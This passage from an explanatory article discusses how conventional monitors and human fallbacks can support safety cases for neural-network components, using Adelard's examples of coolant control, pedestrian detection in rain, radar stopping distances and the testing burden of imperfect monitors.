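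The approach works best where the monitor does not have to judge whether the AI is right. Suppose a network adjusts coolant flow within a range in which every setting is safe. Even random settings could not cause an accident, so the safety case does not need a functional profile of the network, although its owner will still want to know whether it is useful. In another of Adelard's examples, the AI proposes designs and conventional software checks each one before anyone builds it. A 99 percent failure rate would be tolerable as long as the check is sound.

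Perception is harder to monitor, because a monitor has to find a pedestrian itself to detect that the network missed one. If a simple program could do that reliably, developers would use it instead of the network. Adelard distinguishes monitors that check the surroundings, the component's internal state, and its output. All three have trouble detecting that the network has missed a pedestrian in rain.

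- A monitor of the surroundings can measure rain with a sensor, but the amount of rain is only loosely related to what the camera can see. A monitor that judges the camera image itself usually depends on training data, and so has many of the same weaknesses as the detector.
- A monitor of the internal state relies on the network's own signals, which may look normal when the network is confident and wrong.
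- A monitor of the output can reject an impossible result, such as a car that jumps ten metres between two frames. An empty road is a perfectly possible result.

A radar avoids much of this because it senses the pedestrian in a different way, but the monitor must also react early enough for the car to stop. At 50 km/h, a car whose brakes respond after one second needs about 28 metres to stop on a dry road, decelerating at 7 m/s², and about 38 metres on a wet one, at 4 m/s². A radar that reliably finds pedestrians at 30 metres therefore detects them early enough in dry weather, but too late in the rain that blinds the camera.

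An imperfect monitor can still reduce what engineers have to prove about the detector, but only if they know how often it misses the detector's failures. Suppose the two must not fail together more than once in a million demands. If the monitor misses 1 percent of the detector's failures, the detector can be allowed to fail once in 10,000 demands, which takes about 30,000 failure-free tests to show instead of 3 million. But demonstrating the 1 percent figure takes 299 detector failures, and a detector that fails once in 10,000 demands would need about 3 million demands to produce them.

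The engineers can avoid this problem only if they can test the monitor without waiting for the detector to fail. They can do this for a reactor's temperature limit, because a trip at 350 degrees works the same way whatever the network was doing. They can test a radar by staging pedestrians in rain and counting how many it detects, but they must still show that it doesn't miss the same pedestrians as the camera. A small child in dark, wet clothing may be hard for both to detect.

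There also has to be a fallback. Adelard expects that no conventional system can take over many AI functions, so the fallback will often have to be a human operator. The operator needs enough time and knowledge to step in, and may trust the AI too much after a long period of good performance or ignore the monitor after many false alarms. In San Francisco, the cars detected that the dark traffic signals were unusual and sent requests for help, but too many requests came at once.
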